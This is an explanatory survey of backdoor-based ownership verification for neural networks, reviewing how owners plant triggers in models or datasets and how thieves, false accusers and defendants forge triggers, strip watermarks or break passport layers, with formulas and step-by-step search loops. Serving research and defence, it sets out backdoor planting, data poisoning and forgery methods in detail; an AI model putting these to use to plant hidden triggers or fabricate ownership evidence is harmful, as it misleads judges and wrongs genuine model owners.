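# Forged triggers in neural-network ownership verification

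## What an ownership test checks and who might cheat it

Training a neural network takes a lot of data, computation and skilled work, but copying one takes almost none. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for owners to show that someone else's model is a copy of theirs or was trained on their data. The field calls this ownership verification. In one common method, the owner secretly makes the model give a pre-chosen answer to any input with a certain mark, while it handles ordinary inputs as usual. If a competitor's model gives the same answer to marked inputs, the owner has a piece of evidence.

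Evidence from an ownership test is weaker if someone other than the owner could produce it. A forged trigger is a mark that passes the test even though the person presenting it never planted it in the model or the data. Several groups have built forged triggers since 2019, and others have designed tests meant to resist them.

### A classifier and its backdoor

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. It labels the image with the most probable class. The usual test collection, CIFAR-10, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including ship and truck. For a photograph of a ship, a good classifier might return 0.95 for "ship", 0.03 for "truck" and close to zero for each of the other classes. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until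 its outputs agree as closely as possible with the labels on a set of examples, whether or not those labels are sensible.

Suppose somebody takes a few thousand of the 50,000 training images, stamps a small cross in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "truck". A network trained on the mixture learns the ten classes from the untouched images, and also learns to classify any image with a cross as "truck". This association is a backdoor, the cross is its trigger, and "truck" is the target label. Many papers call the trigger a watermark. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the stamping step as x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where x is the image, p is the pattern, and m is a mask that is 1 at every pixel the pattern replaces and 0 elsewhere.

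*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the technique as a warning to people who outsource training. Its triggers included a small "x" in the corner of handwritten digits and a yellow sticky note that made the network mistake a stop sign for another sign. Accuracy on clean road signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a customer who checked only ordinary performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

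An owner who wants to mark a model needs the same two properties, a reliable reaction to the trigger and little loss of accuracy. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) marked a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with a cross much like the one above. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 92.13% to 91.92%. The trigger success rate, the share of test images with the cross that received the target label, was 100%. Marking fewer images works less reliably. In *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put a 5-by-5-pixel square on 1% of the images and reached a success rate of about 90%.

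Instead of using a pattern, the owner can teach the model unusual labels for a list of particular inputs, called a trigger set. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) evaluated trigger sets of 200 images. Some versions used altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and another used photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The labels were either all "airplane" or varied from picture to picture. Unlike a pattern such as a cross, which the owner can add to any image, a trigger set of this kind is limited to its 200 images.

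Researchers have since applied the idea beyond images. In *Backdoor4Good*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a secret marker in the prompt makes a language model print a fixed string naming its makers.

### Marking a model and marking a dataset

Owners use backdoors to protect trained networks and datasets. In model ownership, the owner has trained a network and looks for copies of it. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, considered a company that sells a trained network and fears that a customer will pass it on. In dataset ownership, the owner has published a collection of images and checks whether anyone trained a model on it without permission. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, proposed an early version of this check. The two procedures run as follows, with the cross and the truck as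 the example.

| Stage | Model ownership | Dataset ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The owner trains a classifier on ordinary images and on images with the cross, labelled "truck" | The owner stamps the cross on a share of the images and labels them "truck" |
| Release | The owner sells the classifier or rents out access to it | The owner publishes the images, for research use only |
| Suspicion | A rival offers a classifier that looks like a copy | A company sells a classifier that may have learned from the images |
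| Queries | The owner or a judge sends it images with the cross | The owner or a judge sends it the same images with and without the cross |
| Verdict | Enough "truck" answers count as evidence of copying | A clear rise in "truck" answers counts as evidence of training on the dataset |

A copy in the left-hand column may be an exact duplicate or a stolen network that the thief has trained a little further. It may also be a surrogate, which the thief builds by sending the original many inputs and training a new network on its outputs.

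The model owner controls the whole training process and can adjust it until the backdoor holds. The dataset owner controls only the data, so the backdoor has to form while somebody else chooses the architecture and runs the training. The model owner can also keep the trigger secret until there is a dispute, whereas the dataset owner has published thousands of examples of it, which anyone who looks carefully enough may find.

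In both cases the tester often has only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the parameters. Some services return all ten probabilities, so the tester can measure how much the cross raises the probability of "truck" on average (ΔP) and compute a p-value for the rise. Others return only the label. The usual check for a trigger set is whether the share of trigger inputs that fail to receive their expected labels stays within a limit, which *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023) calls ε. With ε at 10% and 200 trigger inputs, a suspect model can miss up to 20 and still count as a match.

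### What the judge can observe

An ownership dispute involves a claimant, who may or may not be the real owner; a suspect, who runs the model under test; and a judge, who runs the test and decides. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines 16 published schemes and describes a common procedure for them. The claimant submits a trigger set and a commitment, which is a cryptographic record that prevents anyone from changing the set afterwards. The judge runs the trigger set on the claimant's own model and on the suspect model, and accepts the claim if both give enough of the unusual labels and the dates are in order. The judge can do this without the suspect's knowledge.

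The judge must decide whether somebody copied a model or trained on certain images, but observes only how the suspect model responds today. The test therefore relies on the assumption that an independent model, built without the claimant's model or data, would not classify a ship with a cross on it as a truck. This is a fair assumption for an arbitrary cross. When the 2022 study by Li and colleagues added its triggers to images and ran them through models trained on clean data, the probability of the target label hardly changed. But the triggers in that experiment were simply picked, so the result gives no assurance about a pattern found by searching for whatever makes models output "truck".

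For years, researchers mostly studied a different kind of cheating, removal. A thief who suspects a backdoor can prune the network, which means deleting the neurons that seem to carry it, or train it further on clean images in the hope that the backdoor fades. If that works, the owner's test fails to identify the stolen model. Forging doesn't require removing the owner's backdoor. The owner's test still succeeds, but so does a second test with somebody else's trigger, or a test succeeds against a model that nobody stole. A backdoor that survives every attempt at removal may therefore still be poor evidence of ownership. In 2018, Adi and colleagues had already given separate definitions for a mark that is hard to remove and a claim that is hard to fake.

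Adjusting the judge's threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues point out that a strict threshold makes false claims harder but lets a thief escape by weakening the backdoor a little, while a lenient one makes escape harder but false claims easier.

### Wrong answers that nobody planted

Forgers can search for inputs to pass off as triggers because ordinary, honestly trained classifiers make strange mistakes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could get almost any label they wanted for a correctly classified photograph by changing its pixels by amounts a person can hardly see. They got a series of unrelated pictures classified as ostriches this way. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example.

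Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple addition to explain how tiny changes to a picture can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a simple classifier chooses between "ship" and "truck". It multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours, each number between 0 and 1) by a weight of size 0.1, positive or negative, and adds up the results to get a score for "truck". It gives a certain photograph 90% for "ship" and 10% for "truck". Shifting every number by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, adds 0.001 to the score each time, or about 3.07 in total. In a standard classifier of this type, that multiplies the odds of "truck" by e^3.07, or roughly 22. The odds go from 1 to 9 against to about 2.4 to 1 in favour, so the classifier now gives "truck"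 a probability of 71%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly have cancelled each other out.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the model's error, then moves every pixel one small step in that direction. This computation requires the parameters of the model or of another model that behaves similarly.

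A forger may need only a similar model, because Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer. An example made for one model can also fool another with a different architecture, or one trained on entirely different pictures. The transfer rate varies a good deal. On handwritten digits, examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the unaltered images. In the other direction, the rate was 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. These figures probably overstate a forger's chances, since they count any wrong label and a forger usually needs a particular one. However, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest alterations that would work, and a forger can use larger ones.

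Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial examples, which exploit flaws in an honestly trained model, from backdoors, which someone has put into the model. A judge would like to make the same distinction, but with black-box access the two look the same. In either case, the judge might see only a picture of a ship that the model labels "truck".

### Three people with a reason to forge

The first possible cheat is someone who has taken a model and wants to pass as its owner. This thief holds the parameters and can query the model without limit, but does not know about the cross and does not need to. The thief can make adversarial examples on the stolen network, list them with the labels it gives them, and present the list as a trigger set. The judge then has two claimants who both pass, which the literature calls an ambiguity attack. Fu and Li distinguish this from a cruder method, in which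 the thief trains the stolen network a little further to plant a second backdoor. That trigger is not forged in the strict sense, because the thief did plant it, but the judge is left with the same two claims. In both cases the thief starts work after the model exists, so an owner who recorded a commitment before releasing the model has the earlier date.

A false accuser has stolen nothing but wants to claim a model that somebody else built honestly. In the version that Liu and colleagues studied, the accuser registers a trigger set before the victim has trained the model, and so without knowing its parameters or architecture. The accuser does have data of the same kind as the victim will use, and can train several classifiers on it, make adversarial examples that fool all of them, and hope that these examples will also fool the victim's model. The commitment then helps the forger, because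 the false claim has the earlier date. Adi and colleagues had required that nobody should be able to prepare a claim in advance against models they have never seen, a property they named non-trivial ownership. Transferable adversarial examples cast doubt on whether that property holds.

The last forger is a defendant. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that did train on a marked dataset and now faces an accusation. The company wants to make the owner's evidence look arbitrary, not to claim the dataset for itself. It has both its own model and the published images, so it can pick out the marked images with existing detection tools, feed them to its model to learn that the target label is "truck", and train a second, clean model on the remaining images. It then looks for a different pattern, perhaps a faint texture across the whole picture, that looks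 nothing like the owner's cross. The pattern must make the accused model predict "truck" just as reliably as the cross does, but have no such effect on the clean model. If the judge's statistics are the same for both patterns, the model's responses don't show which one was in the training data. A dated record of the cross would at least show which came first. According to Li and colleagues, dataset owners seldom make one because of the cost and trouble, and most datasets are released as a plain download link.

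## The first trigger-set tests and their commitments (2018)

The scheme that Adi and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2018 already included a dated record. It marks the model with a backdoor, which is part of how the network behaves and so has a chance of surviving changes to the parameters. Baum, one of the scheme's inventors, explained in the blog post *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property* (2018) why digitally signing the model file would fail. A digital signature becomes invalid as soon as one bit of the file changes, and a thief can change the parameters by training the network a little further without losing accuracy.

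### Making the keys, marking the model, running the test

The scheme consists of three procedures. The first, key generation, gives the owner a secret marking key and a verification key that can be public. The owner starts by choosing a trigger set, which in the experiments was 100 abstract images, each labeled with a randomly drawn class, such as "automobile". The owner then makes a separate commitment to every image and every label, 200 in all, using a new random string for each. The images, labels and random strings form the marking key, and the commitments form the verification key.

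The second procedure plants the backdoor. The owner can train a new network on the ordinary images and the trigger set together, or continue training a finished network with the trigger set added. Adi and colleagues did both, adding two trigger images to each training batch of 100 images. An abstract image has no correct class, so learning to label it "automobile" hardly interferes with learning what cars look like.

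To run the third procedure, verification, the judge needs both keys and access to the suspect model. There are three checks:

1. Every label in the trigger set must be wrong for its image. Otherwise a claimant could submit photographs of trucks labelled "truck", and every good classifier would pass.
2. Every image and label must match its commitment.
3. The suspect model must give the listed labels to all but a fraction ε of the images.

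An independent model is very unlikely to pass the third check by luck. Kallas and Furon (2022) show in *ROSE* that, with c classes and s randomly labeled triggers, the chance that at least a share r of the labels match is at most about e^(−2s(r − 1/c)²). For ten classes and a required share of 90%, 28 triggers bring this bound below 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. With 100 triggers, the exact binomial probability is about 6 × 10^−78. These figures don't apply to someone who has the model and can search for images that fit, because they assume random labels.

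### How a commitment hides and binds

A commitment lets someone fix a secret now and reveal it later. Adi and colleagues suggest building it from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. In a simple version, the owner joins the label "automobile" to a long random string, hashes the result and publishes only the hash. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the label and the random string. The judge computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

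The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the label from the published hash. This requires the random string because CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, and without the string anyone could hash all ten and see which result matches. The commitment is binding if the owner cannot later open it as "frog". The owner would need another random string that gives the same hash when joined to "frog", and with a good hash function nobody can find one in a realistic amount of time.

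Once the owner has opened the commitments, anyone who has seen the trigger set can train the network to forget it. The basic scheme therefore needs an honest judge who keeps the triggers secret. Adi and colleagues also sketched a version for public use, in which the owner commits to about four times as many triggers. A hash of the whole list of commitments determines which half, roughly, the owner must open, so the owner cannot choose them, and anybody can check that the opened labels are wrong. A single correctly labelled image has a 50% chance of being in the opened half, and a list with many of them would almost certainly fail the check. For the unopened half, the owner uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge argument to show that the model gives the committed labels without revealing anything else. Adi and colleagues left a practically efficient version of this as an open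 problem.

### Accuracy, and survival under further training

The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Model | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
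| CIFAR-10 | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from the start | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Marked from the start | 66.51% | 100% |

The backdoor lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The unmarked models matched labels at about the rate of random guessing, which is 10%, 1% and 0.1% for the three collections.

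Adi and colleagues then trained the marked networks further, as a thief might, with as many images and passes as the owner had used. Networks marked from the start kept roughly the same trigger success rate. Networks marked after training did worse, especially when the thief replaced the output layer with random numbers and retrained everything. Retraining a network for a new task also weakened the backdoor. After 20 passes through STL-10, another collection of photographs, the trigger success rate was 72% for the CIFAR-10 network and 62% for the CIFAR-100 network. An ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 kept only 24%. All three would fail a test that allows 10% misses, although none of these rates could plausibly arise by chance. To measure these rates, Adi and colleagues put the original output layer back on each retrained network, which a judge with black-box access couldn't do.

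Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues later reported in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that they had removed such backdoors completely, using only public data and no knowledge of the triggers.

To test a rival claim of ownership, Adi and colleagues planted a second set of 100 images in networks marked from the start, then trained the networks further. The first set survived, while the second lost much of its effect. Baum called this a bonus, because it would expose a customer who had added a mark of their own. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the same settings and got the opposite result. On handwritten digits, road signs and CIFAR-10, the attacker's set still had an average success rate of 82% after further training, while the owner's had dropped to 57%.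 Planting the second set also took little data and training. With 5,000 of the original training images and ten passes through the data, the attacker's set reached 98% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 84.0%. A judge who finds two backdoors therefore can't safely conclude that the weaker one was planted second.

### Which false claims the definitions cover

Adi and colleagues set four requirements. A marked model should be about as accurate as an unmarked one. An attacker who knows the method should not be able to remove the mark without damaging the model or spending about as much computation as training a new one. The other two, non-trivial ownership and unforgeability, concern false claims. Each is precisely defined as a game that an attacker with limited computing power should almost never win.

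The game for non-trivial ownership covers the case of a false accuser. The attacker, who knows the method but has not seen the model, must first prepare a complete pair of keys. One key is a trigger set with its random strings, and the other is the commitments to them. The owner then trains and marks a model. The attacker wins if that model passes the test with the attacker's keys.

In the unforgeability game, the attacker receives the marked model and the owner's public commitments, but not the owner's images, labels or random strings. The attacker may alter the model, and wins by producing a marking key that passes the test against the owner's commitments. This covers an impostor who claims the owner's entry in a public register as their own. The impostor would have to open the commitments without knowing their contents, which a sound commitment scheme prevents.

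Neither game covers a thief who makes a new trigger set for the stolen model and publishes new commitments to that set. In the first game, the attacker must finish preparing before the model exists, and in the second, the attacker must use the owner's commitments. Adi and colleagues discuss a thief who plants a second backdoor, which they call ownership piracy, but leave it out of the formal construction.

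The proof of non-trivial ownership does not rule out an accuser who submits photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Adi and colleagues assume that a model labels images from outside its subject at random, so an accuser who commits to abstract images will guess most of the labels wrong. For ordinary photographs, they argue that an accurate model gives nearly all of them their correct labels, which are not the ones the accuser needs. But accuracy is an average over typical photographs, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about every picture in a list chosen because classifiers misclassify them. Transferable adversarial examples are one way to build such a list.

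### Does random choice stop a forger?

Adi and colleagues mention attacks that use the network itself to find triggers. They write that choosing both images and labels at random "makes backpropagation based attacks extremely hard". Backpropagation calculates how a network's output would change if each parameter, or each pixel of the input, changed slightly. Training and the usual methods for making adversarial examples both depend on it.

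The claim is plausible if the attacker wants to recover the owner's secret images. Knowing that the network tells ships from trucks doesn't help anyone guess a particular abstract picture, and seeing some of the triggers gives no information about the others. But a thief doesn't need the owner's images and can instead assign random labels to 100 other abstract pictures and turn them into adversarial examples on the stolen network. The owner's random choices don't prevent this. If anything, abstract pictures make the forgery harder to notice, because the judge doesn't know what they are supposed to look like.

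Li and Zhang (2019), in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, had already objected that a counterfeiter could easily find another set among the many possible abstract images, for example with a genetic algorithm. Kallas and Furon named adversarial examples as the threat. They found it strange that Adi and colleagues had not considered them here, and pointed out that no experiment supported the claim. Where the claim appears, Adi and colleagues describe how they drew the images and labels, but report no attempt to forge a set. Adi and colleagues did know about adversarial examples, since elsewhere in the paper they criticise a rival scheme that uses them as triggers, because nobody could say when such examples transfer to other models. That uncertainty would hinder a false accuser, though not a thief.

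Kallas and Furon estimated how much computation a forgery would take, assuming that targeted adversarial examples are feasible, but did not attack the 2018 scheme. Making one example takes about 100 steps, and each step takes about as much computation as classifying two images, so a set of 100 triggers takes as much as classifying 20,000 images. Adi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 60 passes through 50,000 images, which by the same measure takes as much computation as classifying 6 million. The forgery would therefore take about a three-hundredth of the computation used to train the model. This rough estimate is hard to reconcile with calling forgery "extremely hard", and researchers had been making forged trigger sets since 2019.

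### A commitment without a date

The thief can commit to the forged triggers just as the owner committed to the real ones. The thief's commitments are equally hiding and binding, and will open correctly for the judge. If the judge first receives a commitment at the hearing, it proves only that the claimant hasn't changed the trigger set since the hearing began. This stops a claimant from submitting 1,000 images, looking at the model's answers and keeping the 100 that worked, but it doesn't show whether the trigger set is older than the model.

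In their notes on implementation, Adi and colleagues say that the verification key must become public before anyone runs the test, so that nobody can make up a key after seeing the model. They suggest publishing it on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. But requiring publication before the test does not rule out a forged key. Suppose the owner publishes commitments in March and sells the model in April. A customer forges a trigger set in May and publishes commitments to it the same day, and the dispute reaches a judge in June. Both keys were public before the test. The March date favours the owner because it is earlier than the sale, so the judge needs a trustworthy date for each commitment and some evidence of when other people first got access to the model.

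Li, Wenger and colleagues point out that simply preferring the earliest date would let an attacker win the dispute by registering before the true owner.

### Logos, noise and messages in pixels

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2018) tried three kinds of trigger: ordinary training images overlaid with visible content such as text, training images with a fixed pattern of random noise added, and images unrelated to the classifier's task, much like the abstract images of Adi and colleagues. They correctly identified all their marked models through remote queries. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.6% without a mark and between 78.1% and 78.5% with one, and that the noise version was quite sensitive to further training.

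The text and the noise are patterns, like the cross, so a judge can test them on as many new photographs as needed. But other people can use them too. Li and Zhang objected that a counterfeiter who sees a conspicuous mark can copy it onto other images, and the model will respond as it does for the owner.

Guo and Potkonjak (2018), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, made the author's signature part of the trigger. They added a faint pattern m to an image x, giving x + αm, and searched for a strength α at which people would not see the pattern but the network could still learn it. They trained the network on unsigned images first, then taught it the assigned labels for the signed ones. Li, Wang and Barni report that, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, marking the network raised the share of signed training images given the assigned label from 0.022% to 99.98% and lowered accuracy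 on ordinary test images only from 94.53% to 94.25%. Faint patterns can be fragile, though. Kallas and Furon found that an invisible overlay that changes very few pixels did not withstand JPEG compression of the image before classification.

The three designs differ in how they connect a trigger to a person. The abstract images of Adi and colleagues do not identify anyone, so the only connection is a person's ability to open the commitments. Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, criticised such sets for this reason, and counted both logos and their own coded patterns as evidence of the owner's identity. Li, Wenger and colleagues disagreed about the triggers of Molloy and colleagues, arguing that they have no verifiable link to the owner, so anyone who discovers the trigger can claim to have planted it. They have the better argument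 about logos, because anybody can paste a company's logo onto a picture.

Of the 2018 designs, Guo and Potkonjak's is the only one in which the trigger itself carries a message from its owner. In the 2019 version for CIFAR-10, 64 altered pixels encode a 128-bit message, which a judge can read from left to right and top to bottom. But a message can name someone who didn't plant it. The 2019 method keeps the message fixed and moves its pixels around the image to find positions where unmarked networks don't react to the pattern. A thief could in principle run the same kind of search, using a message with the thief's own name to find positions where the stolen network does react.

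## Trigger sets made after a model is taken (2019 to 2021)

In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) tested whether a thief could make a second trigger set for a stolen network, which the 2018 experiments had not done. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a trigger set, as Adi and colleagues had described, and then used the trained network to make another set. The network gave the expected label to every image in both sets. The name "ambiguity attack" for this kind of forgery comes from image watermarking, where a forger works backwards from a marked picture to a second mark that the picture also seems to contain.

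### Searching for noise that produces the labels

The thief needs the network's parameters, some base pictures and a randomly drawn label for each picture. The thief also creates a noise pattern of the same size as each picture. If b is a base picture and n is its noise, the forged trigger is b + 0.04n, and the factor 0.04 keeps the noise too faint for a person to see. The thief then looks for the noise patterns that minimise

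−Σ log f(bᵢ + 0.04nᵢ)[yᵢ],

where yᵢ is the random label for picture i and f(x)[y] is the probability that the network gives to label y for the input x. This sum is the cross-entropy, the same measure of error that people usually minimise when they train a classifier. Suppose the random label for an abstract picture is "frog". If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.02, the picture adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. At a probability of 0.98 it adds only 0.02.

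The search is a loop:

1. Add the current noise to each picture and run the results through the network.
2. Compute the cross-entropy for the random labels.
3. Use backpropagation to work out how the cross-entropy would change if each noise value went up slightly.
4. Move every noise value a small step in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy.
5. Repeat until the network gives the pictures their random labels.

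Ordinary training runs a similar loop but changes the parameters instead of the pictures. It needs the training data because a parameter change that improves the answer for one picture can worsen the answers for others. The thief's loop leaves the parameters unchanged, so the network classifies ships and trucks exactly as it did before, and the thief doesn't need the owner's images to preserve its accuracy. Inspecting the network would reveal no sign of the forgery because the stolen file stays the same.

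The search is also small, because a hundred CIFAR-10 pictures contain only 307,200 noise values, while a network typically has millions of parameters. Fan and colleagues needed about 100 passes through the forged set, which took 100 seconds, or about 5% of their training time. Kallas and Furon's arithmetic implies a much smaller share, 1/300.

### What the proposition assumes

Fan and colleagues also gave a general argument, in which an ownership scheme checks whether the model is still accurate on its ordinary task and whether it gives the labels in the claimant's trigger set. They call a scheme invertible if somebody can make a new trigger set with which a marked model passes both checks. They state that a scheme is always invertible if the accuracy check doesn't depend on the trigger set. Their proof is the attack itself, which keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts a new trigger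 set to minimise the model's error on it, so the accuracy cannot change.

The premise holds for all the trigger-set schemes of 2018, since a network's accuracy on photographs doesn't depend on the list of pictures that a claimant gives the judge. But the proof doesn't show that the search always reaches an error low enough to pass. If the thief may choose the labels too, the thief can easily succeed by running the network on 100 abstract pictures and using its outputs as the labels. If the labels have to be random, the thief must rely on networks being easy to fool, which has to be tested by experiment.

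The proposition also assumes that the thief has the parameters and that the judge looks only at the model's behaviour. The definition does not include dates, so an earlier commitment by the owner could still settle the dispute.

Fan and colleagues compared the two trigger sets before and after retraining the network for a new task. They did the same for an older kind of mark, a 256-bit string that the owner hides in the parameters and reads out with a secret key. To forge one, they chose a different string and searched for a key that would read it from the unchanged parameters, which took 50 seconds.

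| Mark | Original CIFAR-10 network | Retrained for CIFAR-100 | Retrained for Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's triggers | 100% | 25.0% | 43.6% |
| Forged triggers | 100% | 27.8% | 46.8% |
| Owner's string in the parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged string in the parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The forged triggers did slightly better than the originals after retraining, which Fan and colleagues attribute to how they made the forgeries. The difference is about three images in a hundred, too small to establish that forged triggers last longer. But the two sets faded to about the same degree, even though the owner had planted one during training and the thief had planted nothing. This counts against the hope that a judge could tell the sets apart by retraining a disputed network a little and seeing which one fades.

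### Removing the owner's mark before forging

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Lee, Song and colleagues thought that a judge could settle a tie without relying on dates. The judge would ask both claimants for a version of the model that is just as accurate but responds to neither trigger set. The owner can supply the network from before it was marked, which the thief never had. Lee and colleagues therefore concluded that a thief gains nothing from forgery alone.

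This may be too optimistic. Adi and colleagues found that a backdoor is more durable when it is planted from the start, but an owner who does this has no earlier unmarked version and would have to train one. Forged triggers might also work on the owner's unmarked network, because adversarial examples often transfer between similar models. The thief could then claim that this network carries the thief's mark.

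Lee and colleagues then tested a thief who removes the owner's mark first. The thief labels collected pictures with the stolen network's answers and trains a new network on them from scratch. For a CIFAR-10 network, the researchers used half of the test pictures and pictures from CIFAR-100. The copy learns the ten classes but often not the owner's triggers, since nothing in its training data looks like them. The thief then runs the search for noise on the copy.

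They tried this on 55 marked networks, covering 11 schemes and five image datasets. They counted the attack as a success if the copy lost no more than 5% in accuracy and the attacker's trigger success rate was at least 20 percentage points above the owner's. The attack succeeded on 23 networks. On the CIFAR-10 network marked with abstract images (the scheme of Adi and colleagues), the attacker's rate was 100% and the owner's was 24%. When the attacker planted a new trigger set in the copy instead of forging one, the attack succeeded on 24 networks.

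All 23 successes came from the 33 networks for handwritten digits, road signs and CIFAR-10. The other 22 networks sorted images into 100 or 200 classes, and copying them with so little data reduced their accuracy too much. One of the schemes of Molloy and colleagues, which gives a single label to a set of unrelated images, survived copying much better than most. On CIFAR-10 the owner's rate was still 95% after copying, so the attacker only tied with the owner.

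A successful attack of this kind leaves the owner worse off than a tie. In a tie, the owner's triggers still work, and an early commitment or an unmarked version of the network can decide the dispute in the owner's favour. After removal and forgery, the suspect model fails the owner's test and passes the thief's, so a judge who applies a fixed threshold would take it for the thief's own marked work. The owner's commitment may be years older, but it only proves the age of triggers that no longer work on the model.

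A judge who looked more closely at the owner's rate might still find evidence of ownership. An independent ten-class model should match about 10 of 100 random labels, and the chance of it matching 24 or more is about 1 in 25,000. In many of the other cases, though, the owner's rate was close to chance.

### Passport layers and how Chen and colleagues broke them

Fan and colleagues' own answer was to make accuracy depend on the owner's secret, so that their proposition would no longer apply. A convolutional layer in an image network produces many channels, each a differently filtered version of the picture. The next layer normally multiplies each channel by a learned scale factor and adds a learned shift. Fan and colleagues replaced it with a passport layer, which computes these numbers from the convolutional weights W and a secret array, the passport P:

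γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β).

Here γ is the scale factor, β is the shift, ∗ is convolution, and Avg reduces the result to one number per channel. With the wrong passport, the scale factors are wrong and the network's answers are close to useless. Training also pushes the sign of each scale factor to match one bit of the owner's signature, so a layer with 256 channels can hold 32 characters of text.

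The judge inserts a claimant's passport and checks both the signature and the accuracy. This requires access to the model's parameters, so it doesn't work on a model that a suspect offers only as a remote service. For that case Fan and colleagues added an ordinary trigger set, which a thief can forge as before. Training with a private passport, which the owner doesn't distribute with the network, also took more than twice as long.

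Random passports reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the level of guessing. Fan and colleagues then simulated an attacker who has all the training data, freezes the weights and searches for new scale factors and shifts. The best forged passports reached 84% on AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and 70% on ResNet-18, compared with about 91% and 95% for the real passports. They therefore set the permitted loss of accuracy at 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18, limits that these forgeries exceed. They also stated a second proposition, that such a scheme is not invertible. One of its conditions is that forged passports lower the accuracy by more than the permitted amount, which they had tested only against the attacks they tried.

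Li, Wenger and colleagues objected in 2019 that the passports have no secure link to the owner, so anyone who finds a working set can claim the network. Chen, Tian and colleagues found such sets with little data in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023). The direct search had fallen short, they explained, because getting a different signature requires flipping the signs of some scale factors. As a scale factor approaches zero, the channel's output fades, and so does the signal that would push the factor past zero.

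Chen and colleagues got around this by adding a small two-layer network after the scale factors. It takes all the scale factors of a layer and outputs new ones. Adjusting its weights can change a factor's sign without the factor itself having to move gradually across zero. The attacker trains only the added networks, the scale factors and the shifts, and keeps the stolen network's other weights frozen.

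With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, this gave an AlexNet with five passport layers 88.2% accuracy, against 88.9% with the real passport, and 80% of the signature bits were different. A ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers reached 92.1%, against 94.8%. The attacker doesn't need the owner's images either. In another test, the owner trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attacker used the other 10,000, and the forged version reached 92.2%, against 93.1%.

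The attack was weaker on harder datasets. On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes, accuracy with ten passport layers fell from 55.4% to 47.9%, although that drop would still be within the 20 points that Fan and colleagues allowed for ResNet-18. Passports made forgery harder, since the attacker needs a few thousand labelled images, whereas forging an ordinary trigger set requires none. Chen and colleagues suggested hiding the positions of the passport layers with a secret key, but left others to develop the idea.

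### Ordinary-looking triggers and triggers from a private key

In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, Li, Hu and colleagues tried to make triggers hard to imitate. They trained an encoder network to take an ordinary photograph and the owner's logo and return a picture almost identical to the photograph. They used a second network to distinguish these pictures from untouched ones, and kept training the encoder until the second network mostly failed. The owner then trained the classifier to give the encoder's pictures a chosen label. A thief would need the encoder to make more of these pictures, and the paper assumes that the encoder's design, parameters and training settings stay secret.

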